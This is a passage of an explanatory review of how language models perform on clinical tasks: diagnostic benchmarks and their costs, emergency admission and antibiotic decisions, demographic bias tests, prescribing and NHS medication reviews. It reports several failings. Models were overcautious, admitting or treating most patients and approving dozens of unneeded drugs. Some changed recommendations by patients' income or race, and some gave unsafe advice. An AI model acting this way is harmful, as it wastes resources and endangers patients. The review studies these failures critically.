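The physicians worked only on the 56 newest cases, while the AI scores are for all 304. The difference in cases probably doesn't favor the AI, because it tended to do better on the newest ones.

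OpenAI's o3 spent about 2.6 times as much as the physicians. MAI-DxO, running the same model with a limited budget, was about as accurate as o3 alone and spent 70% less, so most of o3's spending was unnecessary for reaching the diagnosis.

The prompt may explain part of this. The off-the-shelf models were instructed to "ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis", with no mention of cost. A fairer comparison would include o3 with an added instruction to avoid expensive tests that add little. Without that, it's unclear how much of the saving came from the panel and how much from telling the model that cost mattered.

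One case shows how the panel could save money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and got the diagnosis wrong after spending $3,431. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis for $795 by considering poisons available in the hospital, asking about hand sanitizer and confirming the answer with a blood test.

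Nori and colleagues found a different problem in weaker off-the-shelf models, which considered fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have revealed the right one. The models in the abdominal pain study also tended to stop too early. Off-the-shelf models that spent more were generally more accurate, but the stronger models probably also knew more about rare diseases.

Accuracy still depended heavily on the underlying model. MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several developers, but with o3, the version without a budget raised it by only 3.3 points, a gain that could have been due to chance.

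### What a price measures

F1 counts an unnecessary sodium test and an unnecessary brain MRI as equal errors, though the MRI costs far more and may keep the patient waiting for hours. Using prices also avoids most of CliBench's panel problem, because a complete blood count costs the same however the record stores it.

Another advantage is that evaluators don't need a list of correct tests. Two doctors who reach the correct diagnosis through different tests both get full credit for accuracy. But the price of the tests is only useful alongside accuracy, because guessing without ordering any is cheapest.

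Removing MAI-DxO's budget limit raised the cost by $2,339 per case and accuracy by 2 percentage points. For 100 patients, that is about $234,000 for two more correct diagnoses. The extra testing might be worth the cost for a treatable cancer but not for a mild illness. The gain amounts to only about 6 of the 304 cases, so it may be due to chance.

A test's price may not reflect the harm it does. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would also have to consider risk, discomfort, waiting times and whether a test is available. For the woman with septic shock, an hour's delay could matter more than several thousand dollars.

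On the paper's 56 newest cases, MAI-DxO spent $5,084 per case when it could order several tests together and $3,991 when it had to make one request at a time, with 83.9% accuracy either way. Ordering one test at a time cost about a fifth less because some results made other tests unnecessary. But in a hospital, it would require repeated blood draws and make patients wait longer for a diagnosis. The physicians also made one request at a time, which may have kept their costs down compared with the AI's.

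The bill can also depend on how a request is phrased, so a low bill doesn't always mean that the diagnosis required few tests. In a case about a 63-year-old woman with shortness of breath and swelling, MAI-DxO submitted a question about any scans from the past few months, and the gatekeeper described two CT scans and an MRI in detail. SDBench would have charged for the same scans if MAI-DxO had ordered them, but the question was part of a $300 visit. The question was reasonable, since real doctors also look up old scans.

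### Hard cases and made-up results

The same case shows how much can depend on the gatekeeper's made-up results. After 15 questions, MAI-DxO ranked IgG4-related disease, in which the immune system causes swelling and scarring in several organs, as the most likely diagnosis. It ordered a blood test for the antibody IgG4 and a few inexpensive tests. The antibody level was normal, so MAI-DxO moved the disease to third place and requested a biopsy to look for Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare blood cancer. The biopsy showed cells typical of that cancer.

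This is a sensible sequence, with each result changing the next choice. But the gatekeeper, which had access to the true diagnosis, had made up both the antibody level and the biopsy result. Real biopsies sometimes miss the diseased tissue or give an unclear answer. Made-up results that always fit the diagnosis would make tests more informative than they are in a hospital, so a model that orders the right test would look better than it should. The physicians used the same gatekeeper, so this could inflate their scores too, but it would most help those who order the decisive test.

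The choice of cases also favors testing. The journal selects difficult, instructive cases, and none of the patients is healthy or has a harmless condition, so an expensive search for a rare disease often succeeds. In ordinary patients with the same symptoms, that search would usually find nothing or a harmless abnormality that leads to more tests. As Nori and colleagues note, SDBench can't measure false alarms.

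The physicians had several disadvantages. They could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, partly because the original cases are on the internet. They were all generalists, although patients with such illnesses would usually see a specialist. They were also asked to finish as many cases as possible, and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Their score of 19.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a hospital would solve these cases, and the claim that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as physicians applies only to generalists working without help.

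### What changed in the 2026 study

*Science* published a new version of the study on October 22, 2026, which Microsoft announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The most important change is that some physicians could now use textbooks and internet searches. According to a Korean news report, 박's *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), these physicians were right in 36% of the cases, compared with 22% for those without the aids. MAI-DxO scored 83%. The aids reduced its lead from 61 to 47 points, which addresses part of the objection to the first study but still leaves a very large gap.

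The new study also includes more typical patients, from emergency departments. 박 reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% on these cases and physicians 47%. The cases probably come from MIMIC, the same database as the 2,400 patients with abdominal pain. The project page, *SDBench* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, lists a set of MIMIC cases alongside those from the journal. Even so, these scores are not comparable with the Llama 2 models' scores on the patients with abdominal pain, since the diseases and the rules are different.

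The panel seems to matter less for such patients. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that its gains were limited in emergency cases and that results depended strongly on the underlying model. This may be because the panel helps mainly by questioning an early suspicion, which is less useful when the obvious diagnosis is usually right. A hospital that wants help with ordinary emergencies might therefore get most of the benefit from a good model with a simple prompt.

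Microsoft has released the code, so other researchers can measure the accuracy and spending of newer models. But the physicians were generalists, and the gatekeeper makes up missing results. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO's recommendations with those of physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital whose records make up MIMIC. If the physicians order only the tests they choose themselves, the results of any other tests MAI-DxO recommends will be unknown. The study could then show how often MAI-DxO and the physicians disagree, but in many cases not which was right.

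## Emergency department decisions

Most people who come to an emergency department are less ill than the patients in SDBench. Some need a hospital bed, a scan or an antibiotic, and many can go home without any of them. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether two OpenAI models could decide which real patients needed each of these. Both models are long out of date, but the study shows how a model can find almost everyone who needs a treatment and still be of little use.

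### Three yes-or-no questions

Williams and colleagues drew their cases from 251,401 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. For each case, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo read the history and physical examination from the emergency doctor's first note, then answered a single question about whether the patient should be admitted, have a scan or X-ray, or receive antibiotics. The recorded decision counted as the correct answer.

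For each question, the researchers used 10,000 visits, half with a recorded "yes" and half with a recorded "no". They also used 1,000 visits with "yes" and "no" answers in their natural proportions. Of these patients, 238 were admitted, 630 had imaging and 172 received antibiotics. A resident physician with two years of postgraduate training answered the same questions from the same parts of the notes.

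The results are reported as sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of patients with a recorded "yes" for whom the model also predicts "yes". Specificity is the equivalent share for "no". A model that always predicts "yes" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so neither number means much without the other.

The table shows the results for the 1,000 visits with the simplest prompt, in percent.

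| | Resident | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission, sensitivity | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| Admission, specificity | 90 | 6 | 25 |
| Imaging, sensitivity | 84 | 98 | 89 |
| Imaging, specificity | 70 | 15 | 49 |
| Antibiotics, sensitivity | 56 | 94 | 62 |
| Antibiotics, specificity | 83 | 22 | 86 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended admitting 951 of the 1,000 patients, and GPT-4 Turbo recommended admitting 805. Each missed only one of the 238 patients whom the doctors had admitted, but a department that followed either model would quickly run out of beds.

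Williams and colleagues conclude that both models were overly cautious. GPT-3.5 Turbo was overly cautious on all three questions, but GPT-4 Turbo only on admission and imaging. It recommended antibiotics for 223 patients, slightly fewer than the resident's 238.

According to Technology Networks, one suggested cause of the caution is that the models learned from general sources of medical advice. Such advice often tells readers to see a doctor. That is sensible on a website, whose authors can't examine anyone, but it doesn't help a doctor who is already with the patient.

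### What low specificity means for 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department and 100 of them need antibiotics. With a sensitivity of 94%, GPT-3.5 Turbo would recommend antibiotics for 94 of the 100. But with a specificity of 22%, it would also recommend them for 78% of the other 900, or 702 people. The table shows the same calculation for the resident and GPT-4 Turbo.

| | Resident | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
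|---|---|---|---|
| Needed antibiotics, recommended | 56 | 94 | 62 |
| Needed antibiotics, not recommended | 44 | 6 | 38 |
| Didn't need antibiotics, recommended | 153 | 702 | 126 |
| Share of recommendations that were needed | 27% | 12% | 33% |

Compared with the resident, GPT-3.5 Turbo would find 38 more patients who need antibiotics and treat 549 more who don't, or about 14 unnecessary courses for each extra patient found. This is a bad tradeoff for most patients, because antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and severe diarrhea, and each unnecessary course encourages resistant bacteria. It might be reasonable if every patient were as sick as the woman with septic shock, who could die without antibiotics.

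When fewer patients need a treatment, a larger share of the model's recommendations are unnecessary. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients needed antibiotics, GPT-3.5 Turbo would recommend them for about 19 of those patients and about 764 others, so only about 2% of its recommendations would be necessary. A model tested on a sample in which half the patients need the treatment can therefore look much more useful than it would be in a real emergency department.

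Overall accuracy can mislead when few patients receive a treatment. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the record on antibiotics for 82% to 83% of the 1,000 patients, depending on the prompt, and the resident agreed for 78%. But only 172 patients received antibiotics, so a program that never recommended them would have agreed for 83%. GPT-4 Turbo was at least as good as the resident on these patients, but the evidence for this is its slightly higher sensitivity and specificity with the simplest prompt, not its accuracy alone.

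The comparison also relies on a single resident who read excerpts. An attending emergency physician answered for a tenth of the sample and agreed with the resident 79% of the time. The doctors who made the recorded decisions had more information, so the resident's sensitivity of 56% doesn't mean that residents fail to treat 44% of infections. The record also doesn't show which patients actually needed antibiotics.

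### Asking a model to hold back

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the unnecessary recommendations by changing the prompt. Prompt A asked only for the decision. Prompt B added an instruction to recommend the intervention only "if absolutely required". Prompt C kept this instruction but let the model explain its answer, and Prompt D also told it to think step by step.

On the 10,000 admission cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo's specificity rose from 7% with Prompt A to 37% with Prompt D, while its sensitivity fell from 100% to 92%. Even with Prompt D, it still recommended admitting most of the patients who had gone home.

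Changing the prompt had a larger effect on GPT-4 Turbo's imaging decisions. Among the 1,000 patients, its specificity rose from 49% with Prompt A to 70% with Prompt C, the same as the resident's, but its sensitivity fell from 89% to 76%, compared with the resident's 84%. The model's accuracy was 74% with all four prompts. The new instructions changed how often it answered yes but didn't make it better at identifying which patients would have a scan.

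The request for restraint probably did harm when the decision was about antibiotics. GPT-4 Turbo already missed 37% of the patients in the larger sample who had received them, and it missed 50% with Prompt C. A hospital that used one cautious instruction for every kind of order could therefore reduce unnecessary scans but leave more infections untreated.

Models can also apply rules that doctors have already tested. A clinical decision rule combines a few signs and symptoms into a recommendation, for example on whether a head injury needs a CT scan. In *CDR-Agent*, Xiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads an emergency note, picks a suitable rule and applies it. They report that it avoided more unnecessary imaging than ordinary prompting did and still found most of the patients with a positive diagnosis. The approach can't work for the many complaints that have no good rule.

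### Are newer models less cautious?

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave short descriptions of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, to seven models from 2025 that had not been fine-tuned. One task was to predict whether doctors would admit the patient.

| Model | Sensitivity for admission | Specificity for admission |
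|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 75% | about 76% |
| Qwen 3 | about 79% | about 57% |
| GPT-5 Instant | below 25% | about 85% |

Qwen 3 behaved somewhat like the older models, although its specificity was far higher than GPT-4 Turbo's in San Francisco. GPT-5 Instant would have sent home more than three quarters of the patients the doctors admitted. This error is more dangerous than admitting patients unnecessarily, which wastes beds, because a missed admission can be fatal.

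GPT-5 Instant's caution also depended on the question. Like the other six models, it rated patients as more urgent on average than the doctors did, so it could put a patient too far forward in the queue and then send the same patient home. The task format may partly explain this, because the prompt asked for an urgency level, a clinic name in Greek capitals and an admission decision in a form that would fit into a spreadsheet.

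The older pattern persists in *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark uses real notes from 3,984 emergency visits, and one of its tasks is to decide what should happen to the patient at the end of the visit. Mehandru and colleagues compared the sicker patients who were admitted with the less sick patients who went home. They counted an answer as correct only if both the model's decision and the type of diagnosis it gave fitted the patient's group.

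| Model | Correct, admitted patients | Correct, discharged patients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 80% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 86% | 33% |

Mehandru and colleagues call this systematic overtriage, which means treating patients as sicker than they are. The size of the effect is uncertain because some errors among discharged patients may come from the diagnosis rather than the decision to admit. The comparison also excludes patients whose urgency didn't match the outcome, such as those who seemed very sick but went home, though too much caution might matter most for these patients. Extra reasoning led GPT-5.2 to recommend discharge more often but didn't improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's results.

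Tests of advice to the public also give mixed results. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for consumers, on 60 cases written by clinicians. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that they presented each case under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that the tool rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, yet referred about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor.

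Changing how cautious the model is can't fix both of these frequent errors, because more caution would send more healthy people to a clinic and less would leave more people with emergencies at home. The model has to get better at telling the two groups apart. Other researchers have objected that the exam-like format of the cases differs from how people talk to a chatbot, so the true error rates may be different.

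A later set of models did much better on patients' questions about breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 overstated the urgency in 5.3% of its responses and understated it in 4.7%. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 7.3% and 13.3%. But among the 50 responses about high-risk problems, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in four and Grok 4.1 in eleven. The models were given written questions rather than emergency notes, so the results can't show that the newer models would admit the right patients.

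A model can also be over-cautious with antibiotics by choosing a drug that kills far more kinds of bacteria than necessary. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) compared an OpenAI model with doctors on 493 admissions to a Bucharest hospital. The doctors chose a drug from at least one of three closely watched broad-spectrum groups for 58.6% of patients, and the model did so for 39.6%.

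The model's narrower choices don't seem to have missed the bacteria more often than the doctors' choices did. For the 158 patients with usable laboratory results, the model's choice was active against the bacteria in 110 cases and the doctors' in 97. The model's prompt included the hospital's resistance data, which may explain some of its success. Every patient in the study had already received antibiotics from a doctor, so the results don't show whether the model would prescribe antibiotics to people who don't need them. The model advised against antibiotics for only five of the 493 patients.

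### The same case with a different patient

A model's orders can also depend on things about the patient that should make no difference. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested for this in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The medical details stayed the same, but the patient might be described as Black, wealthy, homeless or transgender. Half of the cases were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*.

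The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, or about six from each model for each version of a case. These covered how urgently the patient needed care, which tests to do, what treatment to give and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

The descriptions changed all four kinds of recommendation:

- **Testing:** The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients with high incomes, and more often recommended no further tests for those with low incomes.
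- **Urgency and treatment:** They directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients to urgent care or invasive procedures more often.
- **Mental health:** They also recommended mental health assessments more often for these patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a six- to sevenfold excess for LGBTQIA+ groups, by far the largest effect it mentions.

The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after Omar and colleagues corrected for the large number of comparisons. But Mount Sinai says the models changed their decisions only "occasionally", so most recommendations probably stayed the same whoever the patient was.

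### Why the test needs no answer key

Williams and colleagues had to assume that the recorded decision was right. Omar and colleagues didn't, because they compared each model's answers to different descriptions of the same patient. Suppose a model orders a CT scan for the woman with septic shock when she is described as having a high income but not when she is described as having a low one. Her income doesn't affect where the infection is, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong, even if nobody knows whether she should have the scan.

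One such pair proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. Across 1,000 cases, these random differences should largely cancel out. If scans are still more common for patients described as wealthy, the description is the likely cause, since nothing else differs.

The design can't show which answer was wrong. The low-income patients may have missed scans they needed, or the high-income patients may have had scans they didn't need. Each error would need a different remedy, and telling them apart requires a doctor's judgement or a guideline to serve as the answer key that the design lacks.

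A model can pass a fairness test and still make poor clinical decisions. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended admitting 95% of the San Francisco patients, so changing a patient's description could hardly raise that figure. A program that ordered a CT scan for everyone would get a perfect score for fairness. A hospital therefore needs to test both whether a model treats similar patients alike and whether the treatment is any good.

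### When a difference may be justified

Some of the descriptions contain medically useful information. A doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient with an infected leg wound but send home a housed patient with the same wound, because the homeless patient has nowhere to rest or keep it clean. Williams and colleagues mention resources at home as one influence on real admission decisions. A model that ignored housing would look consistent in Omar and colleagues' test but might discharge people who can't look after themselves.

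A patient's gender history can also matter. A transgender man with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test, and some hormone treatments increase the risk of blood clots. Ancestry affects the likelihood of some inherited diseases, such as sickle cell disease, which can cause severe pain.

Mental health assessments are harder to judge. Depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ people and homeless people than in the general population, partly because of how others treat them. This might justify a brief question about mood, ideally for every patient, but not easily a sixfold increase in formal assessments for people who came in with, say, a cough or a sprained ankle. An unneeded assessment may also lead staff to mistake a physical illness for a psychological one.

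The difference in scans by income is the hardest to justify, because a low income doesn't make a brain bleed less likely. A doctor in the United States might choose a cheaper test for a patient who would have to pay for it, but the patient should have a say in that choice. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences that Omar and colleagues found.

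### Can prompts or other models reduce the effect?

In the same study, prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. A hospital could instead remove details such as income before the model reads the record, but this would also remove the housing information that a good discharge decision requires.

Biases also appear outside American models and American categories. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three popular Chinese models, Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie, on patients who differed in sex, ethnicity, education, income or insurance. Qwen recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients and rated women as needing less pain medication. The biases differed by model and task, so a hospital can't assume that a model that triages patients fairly will also be fair about painkillers.

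There is less evidence on whether models have become harder to sway than on whether they have become less cautious. The 2026 studies of admission and urgency mostly test whether a model agrees with doctors. Nedos and colleagues could not check for ethnic differences because the Greek hospital's records don't include ethnicity. Omar and colleagues' method would avoid this problem, since a researcher can add any description to a case, even if the hospital didn't record it.

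## Prescribing and reviewing medicines

A patient in hospital may take twenty medicines at once, so a model that prescribes has to get the whole list right as well as each drug. A correct list can also become wrong, for example when a patient's kidneys get worse and the doses stay the same. Researchers have tested models on both writing medication lists and checking existing ones.

### A separate question for each drug

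*Addressing Overprescribing Challenges* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on medication lists from MIMIC-III, the older database from the Boston hospital. It used 14,207 hospital visits and kept about a sixth for testing.

For each visit, the model reads the patient's diagnoses and procedures and a shortened discharge note with the history, allergies and medicines on admission. If the patient had been in the hospital before, it also gets the diagnoses, procedures and medicines from the previous visit. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 shorten the notes and separate out the medicines prescribed at discharge, which would have given away part of the answer.

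The model then answers a separate yes-or-no question about each of 151 candidate drugs, usually "whether the candidate drug is effective and safe for the patient". The drugs that get a "yes" make up its list. The answer key is the recorded list, which has 22.9 drugs on average.

Besides precision, recall and F1, Zhao and colleagues report the Jaccard score:

Jaccard = drugs on both lists ÷ different drugs on the two lists combined

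Suppose the record for the woman with septic shock has 4 drugs, the model approves 6, and 3 are on both lists. Together the lists contain 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 different drugs, so the Jaccard score is 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43. F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 6) = 0.60. For a single patient, the Jaccard score equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1), so it is never higher than F1 and adds no information to it.

Neither score shows whether the drugs are safe together. Researchers often measure this with a drug-interaction rate, the share of drug pairs on a list that have a known harmful interaction. A list of 6 drugs has 15 pairs, so 3 interacting pairs would give a rate of 20%. Zhao and colleagues don't report this rate, although it would be a natural check on overprescribing. However, a long list can have many more harmful interactions than a short one with the same rate. A list of 23 drugs has 253 pairs and a list of 86 has 3,655, so at the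 same rate the longer list would have about 14 times as many.

### How many drugs the models approved

The table shows results for five models that were only prompted and two that Zhao and colleagues trained on the hospital's prescriptions. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | Drugs approved per patient | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.8 | 23.5 | 82.5 | 35.4 | 22.0 |
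| GPT-3.5 | 54.5 | 26.5 | 59.2 | 34.0 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 150.9 | 16.6 | 99.9 | 28.1 | 16.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 149.4 | 16.7 | 98.9 | 28.0 | 16.6 |
| MedAlpaca (medical) | 139.0 | 17.5 | 92.3 | 27.2 | 16.1 |
| Logistic regression, trained | 16.7 | 61.9 | 43.7 | 49.3 | 34.0 |
| LAMO, trained | 23.7 | 63.7 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 47.0 |

Llama 3 answered yes to almost every question, so a program with no medical knowledge could match its F1 score of 28 by always answering yes. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored only about 7 points higher. It answered yes for most of the drugs that doctors had prescribed, but also for about half of the roughly 128 candidate drugs that the average patient's doctors had not prescribed.

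Asking about so many drugs makes long lists likely. Even a model that wrongly approved one in ten of those 128 drugs would add about 13 to each patient's list.

Not every model had this problem. ChatGLM3-6B approved about one drug for every seven patients, which suggests that some of these models tended to answer yes or no regardless of the question. Zhao and colleagues found further support for this in a separate test, which asked whether a drug was a treatment for a disease or contraindicated, meaning that patients with the disease should not take it. Llama 3 classified 88% of the contraindicated drugs as treatments. GPT-4 did so for only 6%, so gaps in basic pharmacology are unlikely to explain most of its extra drugs.

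Zhao and colleagues built LAMO by adding small sets of parameters to Llama 2 7B and training them to answer the same yes-or-no questions. Training cut the number of drugs the model approved from 149 to 24 and more than doubled F1. Much of this gain may come from learning how often this hospital prescribes each drug. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, also beat GPT-4 easily after training on the same hospital's records. But LAMO did better than GPT-4 on records from more than 200 other hospitals too, so it had learned more than one hospital's prescribing habits.

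The list of medicines on admission was the most useful part of the note for LAMO. This fits the suspicion that some of the matches in CliBench come from copying home medicines.

### Why the same models prescribed too little in CliBench

In CliBench, GPT-4o listed fewer medicines than the record did. GPT-4o and GPT-4 are different models, but Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B were run on both tests, and their lists differed greatly.

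| Medicines per patient | CliBench | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| In the record | 18.4 | 22.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7 | 149.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.5 | 150.9 |

The recorded lists are similar in length, so the answer keys can't explain most of this difference. The most likely cause is how the researchers prompted the models.

In CliBench, a model has to list the medicines itself and is told to stop when it is no longer confident, so it can easily leave out a laxative. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the prompt names the laxative, and the model has to judge whether it would be effective and safe. A laxative would be both for many patients who don't need one.

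Separate questions also prevent the model from comparing alternatives. Ceftriaxone, cefotaxime and meropenem could all be effective and safe for the woman with septic shock, so a model could reasonably answer yes to each and put three antibiotics on her list when one might be enough. A model that writes a single list can account for an antibiotic it has already listed.

The answer key matters more for interpreting the extra drugs. If the doctors gave ceftriaxone, a "yes" to cefotaxime counts as overprescribing, although the model only judged that cefotaxime would be suitable. The results therefore show that GPT-4 approved too many drugs when asked about them one at a time, but not that it would prescribe 86 drugs if a doctor asked for a treatment plan.

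A better prompt might help, but changing one word may not be enough. PMC-LLaMA, a medical model, was prompted to approve only drugs that were both necessary and safe, and it still approved 83. A fairer test would be to show one model all 151 drug names at once, ask it to choose a list, and compare that list with its answers about each drug separately.

### Checking prescriptions for real NHS patients

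In a medication review, the reviewer checks the drugs a patient already takes for problems such as a harmful combination, a missing blood test or a drug the patient no longer needs, and then proposes a change. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM reviews on records from Cheshire and Merseyside in England, which cover about 2.1 million adults.

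They chose 300 patients from a test set of 200,000:

- 100 met a prescribing safety indicator, a rule that detects a known risk, such as a patient taking methotrexate without folic acid;
- 100 met no indicator but were similar in age, sex, number of medicines and recent contact with their doctor;
- 100 more met no indicator, half of them flagged by the model and half not.

The researchers excluded 23 patients because of data problems, which left 277. By design, the sample contains far more complicated patients than a typical doctor's practice.

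The main model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Normand and colleagues gave it a long prompt and each patient's coded history in date order, without training it for the task. The prompt included no worked patient cases, and the model had no access to drug references or guidelines. The records contained diagnoses, medicines and test results but not the doctors' full notes.

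An experienced clinician saw the same history and the model's answer, and marked whether each problem the model reported was real, whether the model had missed any, and whether its proposed change was right.

Normand and colleagues had first tried to get the correct answers from the records. After reviews coded as finding a problem, 30.8% of medicines changed within three months, compared with 30.2% after reviews coded as finding none. The researchers therefore couldn't tell from the records which patients had needed a change.

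### Noticing a problem and fixing it

The clinician found that 206 of the 277 patients needed a change. The table shows how far the model got with them.

| Result | Patients | Share of the 206 |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the patient | 206 | 100% |
| It also identified every problem correctly | 121 | 59% |
| It also proposed a fully correct change | 71 | 34% |

The model detected a problem in every patient who needed a change, but gave a fully correct answer for only about a third of them. Normand and colleagues report a higher overall figure of 46.9% because they include 59 patients for whom the model correctly proposed no change. In the 121 cases where the model had identified every problem, the clinician judged its proposal partly correct in 46 and wrong in only four.

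The perfect detection rate is less impressive because three quarters of these patients had a problem. But the model flagged only 12 of the 71 patients who had no problem.

The clinician saw the model's answers before forming an independent opinion, and may also have been too ready to agree with them. When Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient, its answers often changed, especially for patients it had not flagged at first. From this they calculate that its agreement with the clinician on who needed a change should have been about 88% at most. Actual agreement was 96%, which suggests the model's answers influenced the clinician.

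The model flagged 46% of patients who met no safety indicator. At that rate, nearly a million adults across the region would need a review. The clinician agreed with 46 of the 51 flags checked in this group, so most would be correct. But the health service would still need people to decide what to do about them, which the model did badly.

Models look much better on multiple-choice tests. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) compares models with pharmacists on questions about reviewing prescriptions. Grok 4 answered 94.1% correctly, while the most senior group of pharmacists scored 90.2%. Each of those questions has one right option, whereas the NHS model had to write its own plan.

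### Five kinds of failure

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without enough information | 51 | Pausing methotrexate without asking the specialist who manages it |
| Applying a guideline without considering the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines for a very frail 80-year-old |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Starting insulin for a woman who must already be getting it from a hospital |
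| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Believing that the heart drug Monomil XL contains clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots |
| Taking steps in an unsafe order | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before arranging another |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors. A drug database would have corrected the mistake about Monomil XL, but it would not have shown that the frail woman had probably stopped her heart medicines as part of her end-of-life care. Doctors' notes might have shown this, so some of these failures come from the missing notes as well as poor judgement.

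In one of the simplest cases, a 56-year-old woman was taking ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as one 2.5 mg tablet and one 1.25 mg tablet. The model flagged the two prescriptions as too high a dose and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. But her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet contains, so the model's advice would have cut her dose by a third.

The model only had to add the two doses and consider why a doctor might want the total, which required no rare medical knowledge. The prompt included a warning that duplicate prescriptions are a common way to reach a dose that no single tablet provides. The model made a similar mistake with another woman's perindopril, recommending that she replace her 2 mg and 4 mg tablets with a 6 mg tablet that doesn't exist.

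The prompt may have caused some of the other failures. Normand and colleagues wanted to avoid vague advice to see a doctor, so they told the model to propose a specific action and did not accept a referral by itself. But when a specialist manages a drug such as methotrexate, asking that specialist may be the right first step.

The most dangerous recommendation was to stop verapamil at once in a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Verapamil can make heart failure worse, so the model had identified a real problem. But the drug was probably controlling her heart rate, and she might have needed a safer replacement first. The prompt's example of a good answer also began with "Stop verapamil immediately", although for a different reason, so the model may have copied it.

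This was the only failure that the clinician rated as potentially severe. About 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it, and 7.5% would have caused moderate harm. Errors in emergency prescribing could easily be more serious, since there may not be time to notice and correct them when a patient has septic shock.

### Different patients and other models

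The model did worse with more complicated patients, who most need a review. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.83 for patients taking up to four medicines and 0.65 for those taking at least fifteen.

Normand and colleagues compared several models using an automatic grader. gpt-oss-120b, the main model, scored 0.459, its 20-billion-parameter version 0.334, MedGemma 27B 0.239 and Gemma 3 27B 0.196. MedGemma's lead over Gemma is more evidence that newer medical training helps, but choosing a better general-purpose model helped much more. The comparison may favor gpt-oss-120b, because the answer key came from a clinician's comments on that model's answers. More reasoning didn't reliably help. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b found more problems but raised more false alarms, and its score fell to 0.435.

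They also added a line to each history describing the patient as White, Asian or Black. The average scores were almost identical, at 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471. This is reassuring after the biases that Omar and colleagues found in emergency recommendations, but the model could still have given the groups different advice that scored equally well.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic handle real prescription renewals. State and federal laws don't normally allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signaled it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

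Doctronic's AI system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change the treatment or renew controlled substances such as opioids. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of review. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor checks each renewal soon afterwards. In phase three, doctors check only a random sample.

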